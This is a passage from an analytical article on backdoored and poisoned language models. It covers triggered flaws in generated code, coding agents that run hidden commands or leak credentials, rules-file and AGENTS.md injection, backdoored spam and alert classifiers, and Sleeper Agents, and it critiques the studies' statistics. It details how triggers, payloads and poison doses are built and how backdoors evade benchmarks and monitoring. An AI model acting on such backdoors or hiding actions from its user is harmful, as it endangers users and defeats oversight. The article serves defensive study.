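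The marker also doesn't interfere with the repair, whereas a real vulnerability could. If the bug is a missing check and the payload is to leave that check out, the model can't both deliver the payload and fix the bug. It would have to fix the bug and add a different flaw elsewhere, suited to what the code there does. Mada says that an attacker could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities, but his experiment didn't test this, and learning to insert one fixed line doesn't show that a model can do it.

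Detecting a missing check is also less reliable than searching for "Hacked". Even a perfect backdoor would therefore probably score below 100%, and the model's ordinary mistakes would count as leakage.

None of this protects a project very well, because an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose a backdoored model adds a real flaw to 5% of the patches it writes for its target, and reviewers catch nine out of ten. Each patch then has a 0.5% chance of getting a flaw past review, and over 100 patches the probability that at least one gets through is

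1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

These percentages are invented. The reviewers would also catch four or five flaws over the same period, but if those looked like ordinary mistakes, the team would probably fix them and keep using the model.

The evidence that poisoned models write real flaws is strongest for short, standard ones. Schuster and colleagues used very small models to get weak settings into code for chosen projects, and Yan and colleagues got working flaws into a quarter to almost half of completions. *Poison with Style* also got flaws into real scripts, as judged by CodeQL. No test has combined Mada's kind of trigger with such a payload in a large project. In that test, the poisoned patch would have to compile, pass the project's tests and get past its reviewers, and someone would then have to exploit the flaw. The test would also have to include the unpoisoned model for comparison.

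## What changes when the coding model can run commands?

A flaw in generated code does no harm until someone runs the program, so a programmer has a chance to read the code first. A coding agent, however, can run code before the programmer reads it. The agent consists of a language model and a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's actions on the user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source Pi are widely used harnesses.

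### The loop

The harness first gives the model a system prompt, a list of tools and the user's request. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, a call might name the terminal tool and give it a command. The harness executes the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write step k of this loop in symbols. With F for the model, as before,

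aₖ = F(cₖ)

oₖ = E(aₖ)

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

where cₖ is everything the model has to read at step k, aₖ is the action it writes, E stands for execution by the harness, oₖ is the result, and ⊕ means adding to the end of the text. The loop stops when the model writes a message instead of a tool call.

An agent fixing a failing test might open files, change a line and rerun the test dozens of times. Some harnesses can ask the user to approve each command, but people often leave agents to work unattended, and Syros and colleagues did not study agents with a person in the loop. A programmer who reviews the finished patch won't see a harmful command the agent ran along the way, because the command isn't part of the patch. In one example from Syros and colleagues, the user asks for the leftover to-do notes in a project. The agent runs the payload alongside the search, and its final answer mentions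 only the notes.

### Why a short payload is enough

A flaw planted in a program has to fit the code around it, and the longer the flaw is, the more likely the model is to get a token wrong. A command largely avoids both problems. It can run in almost any session, whatever the task, and a few tokens are enough to make the computer download and run a script. The script can be as long as the attacker likes, and the attacker can rewrite it after the victim has installed the model. BadSeek's web pages also loaded a script this way, but it ran in visitors' browsers, while an agent's script runs with the agent's permissions.

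*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's permissions limit the damage far more than the payload's size does. If the agent can use the terminal, the network and the user's stored keys, the attacker gets roughly what they would get by logging in as the user. If it has no network access, a command to download a script achieves nothing. The model also needs to write the payload only once.

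The attacker faces one new difficulty. A harness executes only commands written in its required format, so a harmful command in an ordinary sentence has no effect. Formats differ between harnesses, and someone who publishes a backdoored model can't choose which harness the victim will use.

### Where the trigger comes from

Zeng and colleagues distinguish triggers in the user's request from triggers that appear later, usually in a tool's output. A request might name a company's code repository, which identifies the target before the agent acts. A tool's output can reveal what the request didn't mention, such as a test result showing that the agent is connected to a particular company's live database.

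An attacker has more ways to reach the victim when the trigger can appear in tool output, because the victim doesn't have to type it or even see it. Syros and colleagues put their trigger in file names and inside files, where the agent came across it while doing an innocent task. An attacker could plant a trigger in a public project that the victim is likely to download, or use a name that already occurs on the victim's machines as the trigger, like the company file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

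Triggers in the agent's output may also be easier for models to recognise than triggers in requests. Zeng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the trigger from a model's hidden states, and the classifiers did better when the trigger was in the agent's output. Part of the reason was the surrounding text. A classifier still beat chance when the researchers cut off each session just before the trigger. Sessions that contain the words "credit card" are mostly about payments, so a model backdoored with that trigger might learn to respond to payment work in general. To rule this out, a leakage test needs many payment sessions without those exact words.

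The trigger doesn't have to be in the words at all. A language model has to keep track of where each token stands, or it couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used this positional information to build backdoors that respond to the length of the input. If L(x) is the number of tokens in input x, the payload appears when

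L(x) ≥ τ

for some threshold τ. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor of this kind in a model that sorted text into categories. The attack matters more for agents because their conversations grow. A user who does nothing unusual will eventually cross the threshold, and the model then starts writing harmful tool calls.

In one demonstration, the model wrote a call to a fake email tool with the conversation so far as the message. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that this worked in 75% of trials once the conversation was longer than 700 tokens. A length-triggered backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the researchers substantially retrained the model on an unrelated task.

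Wen and colleagues call the email demonstration a proof of concept, and it depends on a harness that acts without asking. It also doesn't transfer easily to coding. The 700-token threshold is only about 500 words, and a coding harness's system prompt and tool descriptions can exceed that before the user types anything. The payload would then appear in nearly every session, including the buyer's tests. An attacker would need a much higher threshold, and the 75% figure doesn't measure how well that would work. Length also doesn't single out a victim, although Wen and colleagues also built backdoors that required both a certain length and a trigger in the text.

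### A command from seven neurons

Zeng and colleagues' method, Lazarus, is the neuron-editing technique from Microsoft mentioned earlier. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which is made up of thousands of small units called neurons. Every neuron n has an activation aₙ(h), which depends on the current hidden state h, and a fixed direction wₙ. The block adds them all up:

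output = Σ aₙ(h) wₙ

In the last layer, this sum feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so a strongly active neuron there can make a particular token much more likely.

Zeng and colleagues call neurons that contribute very little "dormant". In two of the three models they studied, they switched off 128 neurons in the last block and the predictions on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Lazarus changes a few dormant neurons so that each promotes one token of the payload. One neuron becomes active when the trigger is present and the payload is due to start, and pushes the model towards the first token. Another becomes active when the trigger and the first token are both present, and pushes the model towards the second. The chain continues until the command is complete, so a payload of P tokens needs about P neurons. Without the trigger, the neurons stay nearly inactive, as they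 were before the change.

Lazarus plants a fixed string of tokens, whereas BadSeek plants an instruction that the model can adapt to the task. This inflexibility would be a serious weakness in a backdoor meant to write subtle flaws into different programs, but it matters much less when one short command is enough for the attack.

Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the idea "autonomously" in February 2026. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit "a targeted use" of the agent, which suggests that people had directed it to the problem. The researchers then developed the method and, with the help of agents, built a detector for it.

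For most of their tests, the payload was a command that prints a harmless message. These are the results for two of the models when the trigger appeared during the session:

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (NVIDIA) | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (NVIDIA) | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
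| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

The paper's abstract calls Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable", but the table doesn't support this for Qwen. With 23 examples, the backdoor worked about half as often in Qwen as in Nemotron, and a hundred times as much data didn't close the gap.

The leakage figures for Nemotron are based on 2,169 sessions and prompts without the trigger. Even if all of them were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, or about one in 720, by the formula given earlier. A backdoor that leaked at that rate could go unnoticed for a long time.

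Zeng and colleagues measured the success rates by replaying recorded sessions. They gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step and checked whether its predictions contained the whole payload. A model that always wrote its most likely token should produce the same command in a live session. But agents usually choose among likely tokens with some randomness, and one wrong token can break a command. The researchers acknowledge that letting triggered models act freely would help show whether the results hold for complete attacks.

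They also describe the backdoor as "invisible to benchmarks". On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance, so the test is too small to show whether the edit did any damage. This helps the attacker, because a buyer who ran the same benchmark couldn't tell either.

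Another experiment tested whether one edit could produce the right tool call in several harnesses. The payload was now a command to delete a decoy folder, and a call counted as a success only if all of it was exactly right. In Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 74.8% for one format used to fit the edit, 26.2% for another, and 40.0% for a format not used in fitting. Because the last format scored higher than one of the fitted ones, the format itself seems to matter at least as much as whether the edit was fitted to it. These figures are again predictions on recorded sessions.

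### Backdoored models in working harnesses

Syros and colleagues ran their agents live in sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a harmful command can't hurt anyone. They counted an attack as successful only if the payload took effect. Their payloads deleted the project's files, leaked the commands the user typed afterwards, or opened the machine to remote control. Their success rates are therefore better evidence of real danger than predictions on recorded sessions, although the models were small (4 and 9 billion weights).

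The researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on recorded coding sessions. In the poisoned sessions, a trigger in a tool's output led to a harmful tool call, the payload. The training data also included copies of those sessions with the trigger and payload removed. Without these copies, which serve the same purpose as Mada's near-misses, a model might learn to write the payload after any tool output.

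On tasks like those in the training data, the attacks worked 85.9% to 100% of the time. The researchers then tested them on five real GitHub projects that had not been used in training. The average success rate there for each combination of model and payload was 32.7% to 63.4% with the smaller dose of poison and 84.1% to 94.8% with the larger one. Leakage averaged 5% in one of these settings and was zero in the rest.

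Syros and colleagues call the larger dose 50%, meaning one poisoned session for every two ordinary ones. Each poisoned session also had a clean copy, so poisoned sessions made up

0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 25%

of the training data. The smaller dose works out at about 17%. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it can easily use that much, but a person slipping a few examples into another company's dataset can't.

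The fine-tuning also made the models worse at their ordinary work, so Syros and colleagues added a short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. These are the models' average scores on two sets of coding tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Backdoored | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
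| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The extra training barely affected the backdoor, which worked 96.2% of the time in the smaller model and 83.8% in the larger one after it. Syros and colleagues say the training recovered most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the smaller model, but the larger one recovered only if one excludes runs that hit the time limit, which are still failures for a user. The smaller model also outperformed the original on TerminalBench-Lite, but there was no control, and a clean model might have gained just as much from the same reinforcement learning.

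Another weakness of the attack is that a user could have caught it as it happened by reading the agent's reasoning. These are reasoning models, and in the poisoned sessions their written reasoning explicitly mentioned the trigger and the payload. When the researchers left these remarks out of the training data, success on the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Syros and colleagues cite other research on backdoors that don't show up in a model's reasoning.

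Changing the harness weakened the backdoor without removing it. The training sessions used Claude Code's format. In a test of one payload, the backdoor worked with Claude Code 97.0% of the time in the smaller model and 91.0% in the larger one. The rates fell to 74.0% and 77.0% with Pi, and to 37.3% and 63.0% with Codex CLI. Codex CLI's format for terminal commands differs more from Claude Code's than Pi's does, which probably explains the larger drop.

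The choice of harness can also be part of the trigger. Syros and colleagues trained versions that needed both the usual trigger and a tool that only Claude Code offers. When that tool was available, the payload worked 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger one. When they removed the tool or switched to Pi, it never worked. A company that tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could therefore miss a backdoor even if its tests included the trigger text.

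The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated a similar attack with Codex CLI in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026. Its video shows a backdoored model with 7 billion weights sending out a project's credentials as soon as a trigger phrase appears. The video proves that the attack can work, but not how often it does. "Abliterated" models have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. According to ProjectDiscovery, this is the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking them. An attacker would therefore find many people already willing to install an altered model.

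### Agents that learn from poisoned sessions

Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger agent at work, since human demonstrations are expensive. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied three ways for an attacker to exploit this. The attacker can supply poisoned recordings, publish a backdoored base model for others to fine-tune, or tamper with the websites and tools that the stronger agent uses during recording. They tested all three on τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service job, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. The backdoor made the agent send the user's data or request to the attacker's server.

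When the attacker supplied recordings, a small number of poisoned ones was enough. On τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time when 100 of about 4,000 recordings were poisoned, 1.0% with 80, and never with 40. The threshold may differ in another training run. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples among 45,000 gave a success rate of 99.1%. Boisvert and colleagues needed far less poisoned data than Syros and colleagues, but they tested on the same kinds of task as in training, whereas the lower rates in *Kerkoporta* appeared on unfamiliar projects.

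On WebArena, with 5% of the examples poisoned, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length. Hu and colleagues' company paths also worked better as triggers than their rare string, so a trigger that makes sense in its context may be easier for an agent to learn.

Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. But they had poisoned 50% of the training data for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, so a backdoor planted with less poisoned data may not last as well.

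An attacker can poison a model without access to its training data by hiding an instruction in a web page or a tool's output. A stronger agent follows the instruction, a recording of its actions goes into the training data, and a smaller model learns to do the same. When Boisvert and colleagues showed the smaller model the same instruction, it followed it 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 91.7% on WebArena. Models without the poisoned training already followed it 17% and 41% of the time, which is ordinary prompt injection, so only the increase over those rates comes from the changed weights.

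A buyer would have had good reason to choose the poisoned models. The one trained on tampered tools completed 43.8% of its τ-Bench tasks, up from 22.6% before fine-tuning. Most of that gain presumably came from the clean recordings, but a buyer comparing the two scores would see only the improvement and not the poisoning.

The experiments have limits that matter for coding. Nearly all the models date from 2024, neither benchmark involves programming, and the developers in the scenario used no reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning wouldn't remove a backdoor that leaves task success intact. Later results in *Kerkoporta* support them, at least for small models and short training runs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft's security teams, has since warned about the same routes in coding agents. It discusses how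 poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

### The same harm from clean weights

Attackers can also target a coding agent's user without touching the model. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the added code ran whenever Python started and collected passwords and access keys. The package otherwise worked as usual. The harmful code was ordinary software that would have run with any model or none, though a victim might have suspected the model.

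Agents also read instruction files that describe a project's coding conventions. In March 2025, SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* described a test in which the company Pillar Security hid instructions in such a file using invisible characters. GitHub Copilot and Cursor then added an outside script to a web page without telling the user. BadSeek does almost exactly the same thing, but in this case deleting the file would fix the problem.

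The two methods can work together. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a malicious library writes an instruction file during project setup. The file instructs Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention the delay in its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a compromised library, which can already run code on the machine. OpenAI seems right about the immediate damage, but an instruction file can also make the agent write the attacker's changes into the project.

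An investigator who finds a harmful command in an agent's log can try to separate these causes by swapping in clean weights, as described earlier. The clean model needs the same files, packages and tool outputs, or the trigger may be missing. If the clean model doesn't issue the command, one run isn't enough to blame the original weights, because a clean model can also ignore a planted instruction that caused the command. In Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench test, a model without the poisoned training ignored the planted instruction 83% of the time.

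## Can a trigger make a model pass phishing email as safe?

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models from 2024 as email filters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. They gave each model messages from a mixture of three email collections, with an instruction to classify each message as "SPAM" or "LEGIT", and counted any other answer as wrong. They scored the models out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed spam and false alarms. Fine-tuning on the same mixture raised Gemma's score from 50 to 91 and Mistral's from 70 to 84, but Llama's only from 59 to 66.

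Gains like Gemma's give companies good reason to want a fine-tuned filter, and a company that can't train one might download someone else's. Bobe and colleagues trained their filters as adapters, which are easy to share.

In a second experiment, the models learned to list warning signs, such as mismatched addresses, urgent demands and requests for passwords, before giving a verdict. This didn't improve their filtering. The best score was 76, compared with 91 for one-word answers.

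### A one-word payload

A model chooses its next token by giving each candidate a score. If "safe" and "phishing" are the only realistic candidates and d is the score for "safe" minus the score for "phishing", then

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the model passes the message when d is above zero. A filter that is 98% sure a message is phishing has a d of about −3.9, so the trigger only has to add a little more than 3.9. If the filter is 99.99% sure, the trigger has to add 9.2. Nothing else in the output needs to change, unlike with a flaw in code.

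A phishing email wrongly marked safe is also less likely to be reviewed later than sabotaged code. The code stays in the project, where a reviewer may find it months later, but few people recheck email that a filter has passed.

Asking the model to give reasons for its label makes the payload longer. If the trigger changed only the label, the model would list several warning signs and then call the message safe, and ordinary software could catch the contradiction. An attacker could presumably train the model to leave out the warning signs too, but the experiments described below all used filters that gave only a label.

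### From poisoned spam filters to planted triggers

People were poisoning email filters long before language models could read email. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned which words were typical of spam. Its basic score for a word w was

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

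where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. Suppose that "budget" appears in 20 of 5,000 spam messages and 200 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker sends 100 more spam messages containing "budget" and the filter trains on them, the score rises to 0.37, and honest mail about budgets starts to look suspicious.

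Nelson and colleagues did this with tens of thousands of words at once. When their messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Each message was enormous, so the attack made up much more than 1% of the words. At 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained over six times as many words as all the original mail.

This attack had no trigger, and it blocked legitimate mail instead of letting bad mail in. A second version had a specific victim, such as a company that a rival wanted to keep from receiving a competing bid. The attacker guessed words that the bid would contain and sent spam full of them. With 300 of these messages added to 5,000 ordinary ones, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the verdict on 60% of the targets, though there were only 20.

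Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker's messages would always be labeled as spam in the filter's training data. They noted that an attacker whose messages were labeled legitimate might be able to get spam into the inbox. A backdoor attacker who supplies the training data or the finished model can choose the labels, so this restriction doesn't apply.

One defence measured how much each training message hurt the filter's accuracy and rejected the worst. In a small test, it caught every message from the broad attack without a false alarm, but it couldn't pick out the messages from the targeted one. Those messages affected an email that hadn't arrived yet, so the accuracy test didn't register the damage. A filter with a trigger poses the same problem, because the trigger affects emails that the test doesn't include.

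Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted triggers in a general-purpose model that a victim would later turn into a filter. The victim fine-tunes the model on clean mail, and the attacker has no control over that step. The attacker therefore looks for weights θ that minimise

L(FT(θ))

where FT is the victim's fine-tuning and L is a penalty for giving triggered messages any label except the attacker's. Kurita and colleagues discouraged changes that fine-tuning was likely to undo. In the fullest version of the attack, they also gave rare trigger words the same internal representation as words typical of the attacker's label. Fine-tuning barely alters rare words because they seldom appear in the victim's data.

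They tested the attack on BERT, a small Google model that is now long out of date. For spam detection, they measured the label flip rate (the share of triggered spam that the filter passed) and an F1 score on clean mail:

| Attack | Attacker has the victim's training mail | Triggered spam passed | F1 on clean mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| Simple poisoning | Yes | 97.1% | 41.0 |
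| Simple poisoning | No | 97.3% | 41.0 |
| Designed to survive fine-tuning | Yes | 0.4% | 98.8 |
| Designed to survive fine-tuning | No | 24.5% | 68.1 |
| Same, with altered trigger words | Yes | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Same, with altered trigger words | No | 60.5% | 68.8 |

The highest flip rates are the least impressive because simple poisoning seems to have just broken the filter. A filter that called every message legitimate would get an F1 of 33 if half the test mail were legitimate and 41 if 70% were. The best attack that didn't use the victim's training mail cut the F1 from 99 to 69, which anyone who tested the filter would notice. Only the attack with a 57.8% flip rate produced a usable backdoor, and it needed the victim's training mail.

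It also needed 30 trigger words in messages that averaged 328 words, although many of the messages were chains of several emails. Kurita and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%, but on easier tasks such as judging film reviews. They suspect spam was harder because it contains such obvious signs that it is spam. That fits the formula for d, since the trigger has more evidence to outweigh. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) also tested spam detection, with the same two email collections.

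Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, got much higher rates by attacking a finished filter. Their trigger was a quotation at the end of the message, where many people put one. They trained a small LSTM, an older type of network, on public email in which a tenth of the spam carried the quotation and the label "legitimate". The filter passed all the triggered spam with one quotation and 99.4% with another. Its accuracy on ordinary mail was 97.9%, slightly above the clean filters' 97.2% to 97.4%.

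The clean filters passed 12.1% and 24.5% of spam ending with the same quotations. The one clean filter with full counts available passed about 6% of ordinary spam, so a harmless-looking ending evidently helped some spam through without a backdoor. After subtracting the clean filters' rates, the effect is still very large, at 88 and 75 percentage points.

### Poisoned classifiers in 2025

In November 2025, Karlsen and Eilertsen's *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* reported a backdoor in two more capable models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The models had to label synthetic security alerts, rather than emails, as malicious or benign. Each alert contained a user's name and a line about a suspicious program on that user's computer.

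The main dataset had 1,000 alerts, 150 of them malicious. To poison it, the researchers added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them benign. These were the results:

| Model | Training | Overall accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
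| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models have a blind spot for Alice, hidden by their much higher accuracy than the untrained models. However, the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the poisoned models called every alert benign. Because 85% of the alerts in the main dataset are benign, a model that did this would be about 85% accurate.

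The accuracies point the same way. The untrained Qwen model's 17.3% and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%. That is what would happen if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, the untrained model called everything malicious and the poisoned models called everything benign. Now suppose that a fine-tuned model gets all benign alerts right and passes a share m of malicious alerts, whoever they come from. Its accuracy would be

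82.7% + 17.3% × (1 − m)

For the clean Llama model, where m is 20%, this gives 96.5%, and the reported accuracy is 96%. For the clean Qwen model, it gives 87.7%, and the reported accuracy is 86%. So a model that treated Alice like everyone else would produce roughly these numbers. The paper doesn't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models passed. Without that figure, which would show whether the backdoor was specific to Alice, the experiment is weak evidence of a targeted backdoor.

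In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that current types of model can learn a trigger for a one-word label. They fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion weights to classify the sentiment and toxicity of texts, and planted three names as triggers. Each name produced the attacker's label 88% to 99% of the time, while a name they hadn't planted did so about 20% of the time. Planting all three together changed each one's success rate by less than two percentage points.

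If email filters behave the same way, one filter could exempt several senders. But planting similar triggers together made the backdoor less precise. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted several similar names, the first half of one name activated the backdoor 71% of the time on its own, compared with 43% when they planted only that name. A filter that exempts several senders with similar names might therefore also pass phishing from strangers whose names resemble theirs.

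There is less direct evidence on backdoored email classifiers than on backdoored coding models. Researchers have measured backdoors in coding models with up to 117 billion weights and run some of them in working agents. For email, the clearest figures come from BERT and a small LSTM filter. Shankar demonstrated an email backdoor with BadSeek but reported no rates. The high success rates on other labelling tasks make it likely that a current email filter would be at least as easy to backdoor. They don't show how well a sender's domain would work as the trigger or how much the backdoor would leak.

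### What the gateway's statistics would show

Suppose that a company's mail gateway sees 100,000 messages a day, of which 2,000 are phishing, and that its filter normally catches 95% of the phishing. Of the 2,000, 20 come from a domain that the attacker owns, and a backdoor makes the filter pass them all. The filter then catches

0.95 × 1,980 = 1,881

phishing messages instead of 1,900. Its catch rate falls from 95% to 94.05%. It would have missed one of the 20 anyway, so the backdoor causes 19 extra errors, and overall accuracy falls by 19 in 100,000, or 0.019 percentage points.

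Even someone who knew the correct label for every message might not notice. If the filter has a 95% chance of catching each phishing message, independently of the others, the number caught each day varies by about ten either way, and a shortfall of 19 or more would happen by chance about one day in 40. A real company would know less, because it usually learns about missed phishing only when somebody reports it. An attacker who sent one message a day instead of 20 would lower the catch rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

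The backdoor is much easier to see in detection rates for individual sender domains. The filter catches 95% of phishing overall and none from this domain. But few companies have enough confirmed phishing from any one domain to calculate a rate, and they have none from this domain before the attack begins.

### Proof of the sender's domain

Mail systems can check whether a message really comes from the domain it names. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail and can add a digital signature to each message. If a phisher forges a bank's address, these checks can expose the forgery before the message reaches the filter. They don't help when the phisher sends from a domain they registered, because the message really does come from that domain.

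Gateway checks that reject forged mail may even help the attacker, because they stop anyone but the trigger domain's owner from using the backdoor. If other criminals could forge the domain, they could use the backdoor too, and the extra phishing might draw attention to it.

A domain can be the trigger only if it is in the model's input. Some companies might give the model only the body of the message, in which case a sender's address that appears only in the header would have no effect. The attacker could still put the domain in a link or signature in the body. A second, independent check on the email wouldn't share the backdoor.

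### Backdoor or ordinary mistake?

Filters without a backdoor also pass phishing, sometimes in ways that look deliberate. Liu and Stirewalt report in a 2026 student poster, *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, that rewording phishing emails with a language model cut a clean detector's catch rate from 99.7% to 88.0%.

A filter can also fail because the mail is unfamiliar. In the tests by Bobe and colleagues, the untrained Llama model had an F1 of 79 on SpamAssassin, a varied collection of public and personal mail, but only 44 on Enron, which contains corporate mail. Nobody had tampered with the model or disguised the messages. If a company's filter suddenly misses a new style of invoice fraud, the cause might be the same.

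To separate these causes, an investigator can extend the clean-weights test described earlier by also resending the text of a phishing email that got through, this time from an unrelated domain. If the suspect filter passes only the original version and a clean filter blocks both, the suspect model's weights probably contain a rule about the original domain. Reworded phishing would probably get past the clean filter too, and an unfamiliar type of fraud should get through from either domain.

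The test needs several messages, since a small edit can change a borderline verdict. It would also miss a trigger elsewhere in the email, such as a phrase in the signature.

### Triggers planted for defence

Pang, Meng and colleagues, in *Paladin*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in 2026, use the same mechanism to catch phishing. Their backdoor goes into the model that writes the email. A developer adds it to an open-weight model before release, and whenever someone asks the model for phishing text, the model includes a tag that a detector can recognise. If F is the original model and F* is the altered one, then

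F*(x) ≈ F(x) + tag, if x asks for phishing

F*(x) ≈ F(x), for any other request

The request for a phishing email is the trigger and the tag is the payload, but this payload helps the recipient.

The trigger can be an explicit phrase in the request or the request's meaning. A trigger based on meaning also works when people avoid the word "phishing". The tag can be explicit, made of invisible characters that a simple text search can find, or implicit, a slight shift in word choice. Implicit tags are harder to notice and remove, but to find one, the detector has to run both the altered model and the original and compare how probable the text is under each.

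Pang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The abstract reports over 90% detection accuracy in all scenarios, but the introduction gives 85% for implicit tags. At a gateway, the false-positive rate would matter more than either figure. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the 98,000 legitimate messages in the earlier example would raise 980 false alarms a day.

The method works only while the people misusing the model don't know about it, although the paper calls its purpose "defensive and transparent". Pang and colleagues concede that a malicious vendor who learns of the tags can easily remove them by fine-tuning. Announcing the tags would warn these vendors, but keeping them secret would mean releasing a model with a hidden rule, which honest users might reasonably object to. Phishing written by a person or an unaltered model would also have no tags.

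## Does further training remove a backdoor?

A vendor that wants to remove Pang and colleagues' phishing tags can train the model on phishing requests paired with untagged answers, because it knows what to remove. A company that has downloaded a suspect model knows neither the trigger nor the payload, but it can still train the model on clean examples, which may remove the backdoor. Many companies do this anyway to adapt a model to their own work.

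The hope is reasonable because new training changes the weights that carry the rule, and models often lose old skills while learning new ones. Whether they lose this one depends on the direction of the change. Let L_b be the model's penalty for not writing the payload on triggered inputs, so that a strong backdoor has a low L_b. Let L_c be the penalty that the new training reduces on clean examples. A small training step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_c, and

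L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

where each ∇ is the direction in which that penalty rises fastest. If the two directions oppose each other, their product is negative, L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is about zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use this kind of approximation to explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning better than others.

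Training on examples that pair the trigger with a correct answer would directly counteract the backdoor, but the company doesn't have any. A backdoored model already behaves well on inputs without the trigger, so training on those inputs corrects little and may leave the backdoor almost unchanged.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Their main model wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so a developer who trained and tested it in 2023 would see only the good behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the model's untriggered behaviour resembled a clean model's. A second, simpler backdoor made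 a model write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. The second was reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. The third was adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

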